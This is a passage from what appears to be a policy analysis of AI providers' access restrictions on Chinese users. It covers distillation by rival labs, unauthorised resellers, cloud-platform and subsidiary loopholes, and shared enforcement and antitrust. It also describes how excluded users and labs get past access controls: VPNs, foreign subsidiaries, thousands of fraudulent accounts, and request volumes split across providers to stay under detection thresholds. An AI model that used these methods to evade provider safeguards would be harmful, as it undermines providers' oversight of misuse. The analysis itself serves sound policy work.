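Another argument is that one company has to act first. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that responsible AI companies "can and should take decisive action", which makes its own rule partly an example for other companies. It is hard to tell whether any of them followed that example. OpenAI had blocked China before Anthropic's ownership rule existed, and it did not adopt similar identity checks when Anthropic began its own.

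A precedent can also lead further than the company that set it intended. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about this happening with government restrictions. They argue that holding back the most dangerous abilities for longer than a few months would eventually require limits on open-weight models and licences for new releases, so people who call for restrictions should say where they would stop.

Finally, a provider may want to keep the power to cut off abuse later, even if it excludes few people now. Bernardi and colleagues note that a company that offers a risky model only through an API can maintain safeguards and remove customers who break its rules. Anthropic relies on that power for Mythos 5.1, which it protects with filters that run as the model answers, controls on who may be exempt from them, and a rapid response when someone bypasses them. This power is a strong reason to keep a dangerous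 model hosted, but a much weaker reason for any particular rule about who may use it, since a provider can cut off a customer in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago.

### Lost access and unused leads

A restriction that keeps a model from attackers may keep it from defenders too. Bernardi and colleagues call limits on AI abilities blunt instruments. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, might hinder a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease.

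Washington's export order of June 2026 showed how this can go wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the administration that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences, and that security chiefs already saw the time for building resilience running out. In the example above, the attackers' six months would keep running while the defenders' repairs stopped.

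Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all customers, while organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. The safeguards can inconvenience ordinary users. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June, it said that Fable's safeguards stepped in during fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that some of the requests they caught were harmless.

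That is a good answer for a bank or a software company with a security team. It does less for the schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan think AI attacks will threaten most. Many of them lack the staff to use a better model even if Anthropic approved them for it, and those in unsupported countries can't get one from Anthropic.

The best evidence on whether defenders use their lead well comes from Project Glasswing. In its first month or so, the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. The browser maker Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 by late May. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send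 reports more slowly.

Progress after that looked poor from outside. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they had received. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already found it odd that almost nothing had been patched, and he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

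Part of this criticism is unfair. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products quietly. Anthropic also has a reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would reveal it to attackers. Finders customarily wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update. Outsiders therefore can't properly check how well defenders are using a lead until much of it has gone.

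Even so, the gap between companies and volunteers is too large for secrecy to explain. In three weeks, companies used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they controlled themselves. Open-source maintainers have to check each report, work out a fix and get it to users they may never have heard of. Others can do some of that work before a report reaches them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

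In the delay example, *F* may be a few months for a company with its own engineers and several years for a neglected open-source project. A six-month lead could cover everything in the first case but almost nothing in the second. Where too few people are available to fix things, a provider would probably get more protection from its lead by paying maintainers than by tightening its access rules.

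## The view that restrictions must be shared

The Beijing founder who lost Claude Code in April 2026 was using OpenAI's Codex by the weekend. People who hold the third view expect users to keep switching like this as long as providers set their rules separately. They would put less effort into perfecting each company's own limits and more into common rules, shared evidence of abuse, and government action against resellers.

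### What each closure adds

The invented example of 1,000 misusers has not yet included a rival company. Suppose there is one, whose hosted model delivers 95 per cent of the restricted model's value for the same $20. If the first provider blocks everybody, all 1,000 move to the rival. Even the casual users still gain $27.50 each. Harm falls only from 53,200 to

$$0.95 \times 53{,}200 = 50{,}540,$$

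or by 5 per cent. Shutting down the resellers as well would change nothing, because nobody would be using them.

An open rival also undermines the argument that a block works by adding friction. When experts gained nothing from the model, a block cut harm by 79 per cent, mostly because the 700 casual users gave up. If those users can switch to a rival at the same price, they don't give up, and harm falls by only 5 per cent in this case too. So the friction argument holds only if competitors are at least somewhat troublesome to reach.

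If the rival adopts the same block, harm falls to 42,000, as it did before the example included a rival. If the reseller closes too, the result depends on the quality of the open-weight model. At the earlier quality of 0.7, harm falls to 36,750. At 0.3, the model is worth $150 to a committed user but costs $300, so only the 50 determined users remain, and they do 15,000 units of harm.

| Channels still open | Harm if open-weight quality is 0.7 | Harm if open-weight quality is 0.3 |
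|---|---|---|
| All | 53,200 | 53,200 |
| Rival, reseller, open-weight | 50,540 | 50,540 |
| Reseller, open-weight | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Open-weight only | 36,750 | 15,000 |

Closing the reseller removes 27,000 units of harm if the remaining substitute is a weak open-weight model, and 5,250 if it is a good one. The weak model makes no difference while the reseller stays open, because nobody needs it. Joint action therefore reduces harm most when the remaining substitute is poor. With a good substitute, closing every other channel still leaves 69 per cent of the harm.

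One reply is that closing leaks also makes the substitutes worse. *Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models and that other Chinese labs then learn from theirs. If closing the resellers held open-weight models to a quality of 0.5, the committed users would give up and harm would fall to 25,000. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and the report acknowledges that measuring it directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says Chinese labs also do serious engineering of their own and expects a crackdown to "slow, not stop" them. American firms also sell these labs ready-made training data, which *America Must Protect Its Training Data*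 (Dagher, 2026) urges Washington to stop under existing law.

### Pooling what providers see

CNAS concludes that nobody in the American AI industry or government has enough "visibility, authority, or incentive" to stop distillation on their own. Companies detect it from what a customer asks, who owns the account, where the connection comes from and how the account behaves over time. A developer sees these signals on its own API but may see very little when the customer buys through a cloud platform. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which give software makers one connection to many companies' models, can send requests under their own accounts, so the company running the model can't tell who is asking.

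Suppose each of three companies investigates any group of accounts that sends more than 100,000 similar requests, and a lab splits 240,000 requests evenly among them. Each company sees 80,000 and does nothing. If they combined their counts, they would see all 240,000 and investigate.

CNAS wants the companies to share such evidence through a forum modelled on one that internet companies use against terrorist content. Each member would turn a suspicious prompt into a hash, a short code computed from the text, and put it in a common database. Matching codes from different members would point to a single campaign without revealing the prompts. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, so this method would catch copied templates far more easily than prompts a lab had varied.

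The natural host for shared restrictions is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that already shares some information and whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI was not a member in June 2026. CNAS would add xAI, along with the routing services, which earn money from every request but depend on access to American models.

Most of these proposals concern distillation, where the companies have a commercial reason to cooperate and the culprits have to send many requests. A person who wants help with a pathogen may send only a few dozen. Companies won't find that person by counting requests, but they might by sharing the details of banned accounts, as OpenAI plans to do among its approved resellers.

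### The White House memo and action against resellers

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent government departments a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Bloomberg Government described the memo as the first major American response to the companies' complaints. Kratsios promised to tell AI companies who was doing it and how, to help them coordinate their defences, and to work out good practice with them. On penalties, he promised only to explore "a range of measures". *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, asked for specific ways to hold the culprits accountable and for a policy linking distillation to chip controls.

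A day earlier, a House committee had unanimously approved a more detailed bill. It would give the government 180 days to identify the labs and the networks of fraudulent accounts behind them, require a public list, and allow sanctions without requiring them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends that discretion because a president who can withhold sanctions can use them to bargain.

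A government can prosecute a reseller or cut it off from its bank, which a provider can't do. Either would be harder for the reseller to absorb than an account ban. CNAS found that CloseAI, which advertises itself as Asia's largest business service of this kind, lists a "ban cost" beside its ordinary operating expenses, so such a firm can evidently budget for account bans from Anthropic. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, with Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao, 2026) argues that Washington already has the tools to go after resellers and calls their sales to China illegal. CNAS is more cautious, and says that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud.

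CNAS would start by putting resellers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. This would leave a large gap, because the department does not currently treat answers from a hosted model as a controlled item. Serving a listed reseller might be embarrassing but still be legal. CNAS therefore also wants a presidential emergency order that forbids American companies to provide AI services to named resellers and labs, and freezes the labs' assets if they carry on. It also recommends warnings to banks and diplomatic pressure on the places where resellers cluster, especially Hong Kong and Singapore.

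Fedasiuk supports listing the middlemen, as Commerce does with firms that reship restricted chips, but concedes that a determined lab will find others in third countries. The aim is to push labs into "slower, costlier, smaller-scale channels". How much that helps depends on whom the government is trying to stop, since higher prices would affect a lab that needs millions of answers much sooner than an attacker who needs fifty. Suppose sanctions raise the reseller's cost in the invented example from $100 to $1,000, with open-weight quality at 0.7. The committed users switch to the open-weight model, but the determined ones still gain $39,000 from the reseller and stay, so harm falls only from 42,000 to 41,750. The determined users would leave only if the reseller cost more than $5,300.

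Shared enforcement also needs governments that trust the evidence and accept the principle behind the restrictions. Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies making the accusations, so Fedasiuk wants an independent body to verify attacks before anyone imposes sanctions. He also thinks companies should secure their own APIs, which he calls "embarrassingly porous", before asking for help. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing but an attack when Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models. Governments in places like Singapore or Hong Kong might reasonably raise the same objection.

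### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have begun to account for competitors' actions in their own safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for models that could cause severe harm, to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause as soon as it appeared.

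Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that it might not adopt some precautions unless others did. In its own framework that year, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. This has a similar effect, since a model can't uniquely enable what a rival's model already enables.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) separates plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of rivals, such as its current protections against help with biological weapons, from stricter recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic does commit to delaying development and release where necessary if it has a clear lead but can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits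 to doing so if every competitor at the frontier can make such a case, until it can match them. It does not promise a delay if a careless rival is about to catch up, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI thought on balance that honesty about this was better than commitments nobody would keep, but feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

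The example shows how that excuse works. Each company's marginal risk is small because the other is also selling. The first can truthfully report that withdrawing its model alone would cut harm by only 2,660 units. The rival can report that withdrawing its own would achieve nothing, since everybody prefers the first company's model. But if both withdrew, harm would fall by 11,200 units, even with the reseller open.

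OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, because a company that stays stricter than the rival it is responding to can slide towards the standards of the least careful developer but not below them. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met those conditions, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Anthropic has since shown that a company may hold back without a shared rule. On 30 November 2026 it said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay that also proposed principles for legislation (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), which fits the view that one company's restraint is mainly useful for getting a common rule. If competitors release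 equally capable models in the meantime, the pause will do little to protect the public.

### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law makes it easier for a provider to act alone than with others. A company may generally refuse customers, but competitors who agree to refuse the same customers can be sued. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

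That suit is about slowing development, which is very different from sharing the details of fraudulent accounts. Just Security expects courts to accept narrow sharing of security information, because they would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. But a company's lawyers would have to assess this case by case, and cautious lawyers would slow the sharing. By April 2026 doubts about antitrust law were already limiting what the Frontier Model Forum's members told each other about distillation.

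In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress put a protection for such sharing into law the next year. CNAS and Just Security both want the agencies to issue similar guidance for distillation, and Just Security wants Congress to follow with a safe harbour. Even with antitrust protection, the Stored Communications Act would restrict what providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS notes that guidance can clarify the Act's exceptions but not widen them.

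Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance without an exemption seems right for sharing abuse data, where the legal risk is probably small and the main obstacle is lawyers' caution. An agreement to deny a model to certain customers is a harder case, because it would also let a few large companies decide together whom to serve. A government that wants those customers denied can pass a law that binds all the companies, which would make an agreement between them unnecessary.

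### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement would go away if people knew three things. One is how many excluded people still get access. If providers' own checks keep most of them out, and rivals have similar checks, a government campaign against resellers adds little. If resellers sell access to anyone with a phone and a little money, providers acting separately will keep spending money on bans that resellers treat as a normal business expense.

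The effect also depends on how close the substitutes are, and close substitutes can defeat shared restrictions as well as unilateral ones. An agreement among American companies does not bind the Chinese labs that publish open-weight models. Dagher reports that one such model, Kimi K3, came close to the American frontier in the summer of 2026. For tasks that such a model does nearly as well, closing every reseller would give a result like the 36,750 in the table. The 15,000 is achievable only for tasks that downloadable models still do badly.

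The last question is who needs to be kept out. If most of the harm comes from people who give up easily, a few providers with similar, mildly annoying checks can prevent much of it without a treaty or a sanctions order. If it comes from well-funded labs and states, those checks will barely slow them, and only joint action has much chance of slowing them significantly.

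## Access through cloud platforms, partners and overseas subsidiaries

A company that an AI provider has shut out can sometimes regain access without an unauthorised reseller. Several of China's largest technology firms buy American models under ordinary contracts, either from a cloud platform or through a subsidiary abroad. Most of these purchases are legal, and some also comply with the rules of the company that sells the model.

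### Who controls a model sold through a cloud platform

The three biggest cloud platforms, Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, rent out computing power and software over the internet. They also sell other companies' AI models. Customers open an account with the platform, pay it and send it their requests, so the model's developer may see little of this activity.

The contract between the developer and the cloud platform determines whose list of supported countries applies. Customers who buy Claude through Google or Amazon must accept Anthropic's terms, which include Anthropic's list. OpenAI has no such control over Microsoft, an early backer that has the right to resell OpenAI's models through Azure. Because of that partnership, Microsoft sets its own policy on selling them in China, according to Ford and Hawkins in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI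 models*.

| What the customer buys | Who signs up the customer | Whose country list applies | Who sees the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| Claude through Google Cloud or AWS | The platform | Anthropic's | The platform |
| OpenAI's models from OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's models through Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's | Microsoft |

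A developer can run a model while another company holds the customer contract. In July 2026 Microsoft began offering OpenAI-operated models in Copilot, the assistant in its office software. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, OpenAI acts as a subprocessor, a company that handles data on another's behalf, under Microsoft's product terms. OpenAI's machines receive the requests, but the customers remain Microsoft's. Under a separate arrangement, Microsoft runs the models on Azure.

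For an excluded customer, a cloud platform is much better than a typical reseller. Microsoft tells Azure customers that they are running the same models OpenAI offers, so a company that qualifies for Azure gets the restricted model at full quality, with an invoice and customer support.

### OpenAI's 2024 block

On 25 June 2024 many Chinese developers learned by email that OpenAI was going to block API traffic from places not on its list of supported countries. The list left out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule was old, since OpenAI had never supported ChatGPT in China, but OpenAI had enforced it unevenly on the API. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* reports that developers had often been able to call the API from China without hiding their location. OpenAI did not explain its reasons.

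That same day, Microsoft's official account on the Chinese messaging app WeChat published a step-by-step guide to moving from OpenAI's own service to Azure. Its statement to the South China Morning Post was more guarded: "As an independent company, OpenAI makes its own decisions" (*Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*). Shortly before OpenAI's block took effect on 9 July, a Microsoft spokesperson told PYMNTS that nothing had changed for Azure (*Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models*). Eligible customers in China could keep using OpenAI's models, which ran on servers outside the country. Liu and Osawa reported in *OpenAI's China Ban Doesn't Apply to Microsoft's Azure China* that three customers of Azure's Chinese service, which Microsoft runs with the local company 21Vianet, confirmed they had access.

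Getting access was fairly easy. Lu reported that customers applied with their company's details or a work email address. Some used OpenAI's models to train their own, which Microsoft said was against its terms.

Microsoft and OpenAI had different reasons to care about China. Kevin Xu, a technology writer quoted by Lu, pointed out that Microsoft gives every region an ambitious sales quota, so its Azure team saw OpenAI's exit as a chance to fill one. OpenAI had no quota to meet, but a revenue-sharing agreement gave it 20 per cent of what Microsoft earned from selling GPT services, according to Liu in *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. If that share covered China, OpenAI was earning money from companies it refused to serve directly.

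On 21 October 2024 Microsoft stopped individuals in mainland China from using Azure to access OpenAI's models, citing "local regulatory requirements", though companies could still subscribe. Azure had been the only legitimate way for individuals to reach the models, according to Feng, in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*. It had stayed open to them for about fifteen weeks after OpenAI's block. Chinese companies were still buying OpenAI's models from Microsoft more than two years later.

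Chinese AI developers competed for OpenAI's former customers. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, announced a "special house-moving plan" with 150 million free tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use. Alibaba offered 22 million tokens for its Qwen models. Baidu made its best model free for the first time and advertised its service as "the hometown cloud". Tencent, SenseTime, Moonshot and others also made offers.

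It is hard to say how many customers accepted. An executive at iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, said that use of its API surged after the block, but Liu gives no figure. Developers Liu interviewed expected Microsoft's October closure to push more individuals and small firms towards Chinese models. Lu found that developers on social media doubted those models could replace OpenAI's right away, and thought their behaviour showed why, since they had put up with unstable connections and paid middlemen to keep using OpenAI.

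The block therefore delayed an established Chinese company by about as long as it took to apply to Microsoft and adjust some software. Individuals lost more, because from late October they had to choose between a reseller and a Chinese model, though Chinese models were catching up anyway. The block probably sent some customers to OpenAI's Chinese competitors without keeping OpenAI's models from any large company that wanted them.

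### What Microsoft sells to Chinese companies

Ford and Hawkins reported in June 2026 that ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years, mostly using OpenAI's models. ByteDance was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Ant, Tencent and the delivery company Meituan were significant buyers too. Azure's AI revenue in China roughly tripled in the year to June 2025, faster than in any other sales territory.

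China brought in only about 1.5 per cent of Microsoft's revenue in 2024. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026) reported that some executives wanted to leave in 2023 because the political risk seemed too high for so little return. Microsoft stayed partly because it had built a profitable business serving the overseas operations of companies like ByteDance. People interviewed by Ford and Hawkins said much of the AI spending also supports expansion abroad, although it is unclear how the buyers use the models. An Ant spokesperson said the company's core products don't rely on anyone else's models.

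Microsoft does observe some limits:

- It sells AI models in China only to established companies and not to individual developers.
- It keeps OpenAI's models out of its data centres in China, for fear that somebody would steal them, so customers connect to servers in places such as Singapore.
- It uses automated monitoring to help stop customers from building competing products, but Chinese customers get no extra scrutiny.

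Keeping the servers abroad protects the model's weights and lets Microsoft cut off a customer later, but it doesn't protect the model's answers, which are what a lab needs for distillation. All the Chinese buyers that Ford and Hawkins named train their own AI models. OpenAI has complained privately that Microsoft does too little to stop Chinese companies from copying its work.

The sales continued despite those complaints. On 18 November 2026, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly another $500 million on Azure, mainly for OpenAI's models. Microsoft believes that ByteDance mostly uses the models for tasks such as software development, according to 吕's *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同* (2026). Nobody in these reports accuses ByteDance itself of distilling them. But *ByteDance nears $500m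 Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) cites an October report that two other Chinese labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot, trained new models on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had reason to worry.

OpenAI has had chances to change this. It renegotiated its partnership with Microsoft in late 2025 and again in April 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business. Two months later, Microsoft was still setting its own policy for China, so OpenAI either didn't ask for control over Microsoft's sales there or didn't get it.

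Which users get in through a partner matters more than how many. In the invented example of 1,000 misusers, blocking the official channel cut harm from 53,200 units to 42,000, because the 300 people who persisted all had to use a mediocre reseller. Suppose 25 of the 50 determined misusers work for companies that qualify for the partner's service, which has full quality and costs the same $20 as the official one. Harm after the block is then

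$$25 \times 1{,}000 + 0.8 \times (250 \times 10 + 25 \times 1{,}000) = 47{,}000,$$

and the block's benefit falls from 21 per cent to 12 per cent, although only 25 people in 1,000 have changed channel.

Microsoft's rules give access to companies such as ByteDance but not to a lone hacker in Shanghai. If OpenAI is mainly worried about criminals acting without a company, its own block and Microsoft's policy work together reasonably well. If it is worried about rival labs copying its models, Microsoft is selling to the firms OpenAI would most like to exclude.

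### Claude accounts in Singapore and on expenses

Anthropic's restrictions cover ownership as well as location, so on paper they also apply to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. In July 2026 the Financial Times described three ways some Chinese companies had gained access to Claude anyway.

Ant's employees reached their corporate Claude accounts through the company's internal network, which connects to its Singapore entity. ByteDance did not provide Claude itself, but five of its employees said it had introduced a scheme that year to reimburse engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, as summarised in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. The engineers used VPNs to access these subscriptions. The employees' statements are decent evidence that the scheme existed, but they don't show how many engineers used it.

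Other companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries that bought it on cloud platforms, including Azure, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports*. Microsoft does not offer Anthropic's models in China, but a subsidiary in another country can buy Claude there as a local business. Restricting sales by country can't prevent this, so someone has to check who owns the subsidiary. On Azure, Microsoft is best placed to do that.

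None of this broke American or Chinese law, although it did break Anthropic's terms. Anthropic responded by doing more to detect and shut down such access, including looking for signs of users' real locations and targeting transfer stations. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* noted that Anthropic has acknowledged the bans are difficult to enforce.

Ant's arrangement should be the easiest to stop. Anthropic can look up who owns the company named on a corporate account, and closing the account cuts off every employee who uses it. ByteDance's engineers had ordinary personal subscriptions, which may show no sign that an employer refunds the cost. An identity check might reveal an engineer's name and nationality, but not the refund.

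### Customers that OpenAI and Google accept

The following week the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both companies confirmed it. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military, but the listing doesn't make it illegal to sell them AI services. Anthropic refuses to serve these subsidiaries, so this is the clearest known case of one provider turning away customers whom its rivals accept.

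OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. It defended this policy, saying "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. Google said its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, but conceded that geographical limits alone will not stop a sophisticated user.

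OpenAI relies on catching misuse by customers it has let in. In June 2026 it suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba, whom it suspected of distillation, and reported them to the American government. The public learned of this only after the Financial Times contacted OpenAI, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. It is unclear whether the suspended users were buying through the Singapore subsidiary, or how much they had collected before OpenAI noticed.

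Anthropic, which had excluded Alibaba, made a similar accusation that month, telling Congress it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, few enough that no single account would necessarily stand out. Alibaba did not respond to the Financial Times. The company is asking a court to remove it from the Pentagon's list.

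If both accusations are right, distillation happened both at Anthropic, which kept Alibaba out, and at OpenAI, which let some Chinese-owned companies in. The main difference was that OpenAI could suspend users it had already linked to Alibaba, whereas Anthropic had to find thousands of accounts designed to look unconnected. Serving such customers openly therefore makes distillation easier to stop, but only if they distill from accounts in their own name.

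Critics of these sales think the harm outweighs the advantage. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Chinese firms should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in. OpenAI's safeguards can block plainly dangerous requests from a Singapore subsidiary, but most of what a large technology company wants from a model is ordinary work, such as writing better software. If American policy aims to slow these companies down in general, supervising them does little to help.

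The sales also reduce what Anthropic's refusal can achieve, because OpenAI's best model is probably close to Claude in ability for most work. Distillation is a partial exception, because a lab can train on answers from both models, and Claude's may still be useful to a lab that already has plenty of OpenAI's. If Alibaba did copy both models, as OpenAI and Anthropic suspect, it evidently thought Claude's answers were worth having too.

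### What a provider can close on its own

A provider has the most control over companies that buy from it directly. Anthropic can require ownership documents before it opens a corporate account, check them again later, and close the account if they are false. But it may lack accurate information about a customer, as Ant's accounts showed. Regular checks of larger customers would catch many such cases, particularly when a small foreign subsidiary has far more users than it could plausibly employ.

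Reimbursed subscriptions are harder to block. Anthropic can close the accounts it finds, but it can't stop ByteDance from reimbursing engineers for them, and each engineer can open another. More identity checks would make opening an account more difficult, mostly for people who don't work for ByteDance.

The best time for a developer to restrict access through a cloud platform is before signing the resale agreement. If the agreement includes the developer's country list and ownership rule, the developer can later insist that the platform apply them. A developer that has already signed without such limits needs the platform's consent to add them, and OpenAI's complaints to Microsoft show that this consent can mean little when the platform makes money from the sales. Even a strict agreement needs some kind of audit, because the platform holds the customer records and earns revenue from every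 restricted customer it overlooks. Business customers would reasonably object if the platform gave the developer their requests, but it could report suspected distillation and the owner of each large customer without doing so.

Anthropic's contracts cannot stop OpenAI or Google from selling to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Only a government can, and so far Washington mostly hasn't tried. On the day Microsoft's talks with ByteDance became public, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, said that Microsoft should not sell AI to ByteDance (Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026)), and lawmakers asked Microsoft for a briefing (CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026)), but neither step binds Microsoft. Representative Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to technology that foreign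 adversaries use through the cloud. The Biden administration had written rules to keep China from AI computing in the cloud and from model weights, but President Trump rescinded them days before they were due to take effect, according to Fortune (2026).

The US government has moved faster on hardware. Since 16 November 2026, anyone running a data centre in Singapore, Malaysia or certain other countries has needed an American licence for advanced AI chips, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports*. The rule is aimed at Chinese firms that rent such chips remotely. Within a day, Bloomberg reported that banks had paused work on a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance would have used in Malaysia. Some of the bankers called the loan dead, but the borrower, the Singapore cloud company Aolani, said it was working with regulators to deliver the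 project. That week, ByteDance was still negotiating to buy more access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft.

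## Unauthorised resellers and countries that do not enforce

ByteDance can negotiate with Microsoft for OpenAI's models, but a student in Beijing who wants Claude has no comparable company to buy from. Students, freelance programmers and small firms mostly buy from unauthorised resellers known as transfer stations. These sellers advertise fairly openly on short-video apps and shopping sites, so researchers and journalists have been able to describe the trade's structure and prices, but they know much less about its size.

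### Suppliers, stations and customers

In Qian's account, specialists divide up the trade and mostly never deal with each other directly. Suppliers sell a station what it needs to get accounts with an American provider, including ready-made accounts, phone numbers, ways to pay and, more recently, proof of identity. The station pools the accounts and takes payment through WeChat or Alipay. Its customers include individual programmers, companies that send internal work through it, app makers who build the access into their own products, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell to individuals.

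The specialists also advertise to one another. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most stations run one of two free programs by the same developer, and that the newer program's page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen of them sell access to AI models, seven sell network connections and two sell AI accounts.

Free software makes it cheap to enter the business. In *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a report by China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), one operator put the cost of opening a station at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, roughly $300 to $700. The report also mentions a factory worker who set one up by following a tutorial and then took in about 1,000 to 10,000 yuan a day in customer payments.

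These low costs help explain why a replacement can open so soon after a provider shuts a station. The old station's customers bear much of the loss, because they pay in advance and rarely get their money back. Qian notes that larger stations face a greater risk of punishment in China, which gives operators a reason to stay small.

### How a station can charge a tenth of the price

Qian found that stations usually charged one yuan, about 14 cents, for usage that Anthropic would price at a dollar. By June 2026, 中国新闻周刊 was quoting advertisements for Claude at 7 per cent of the official price. An operator under the pseudonym Mo Li had seen rivals charge as little as 3 per cent, and thought that anyone whose costs were below a tenth of the official price was almost certainly relying on illegal supply.

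Some of the discount comes from cheap accounts. Stations collect free trial credit, buy other people's unused allowances, and resell discounts meant for companies or universities. They also share flat-rate subscriptions among many customers, because heavy use costs far less on a subscription than through the API.

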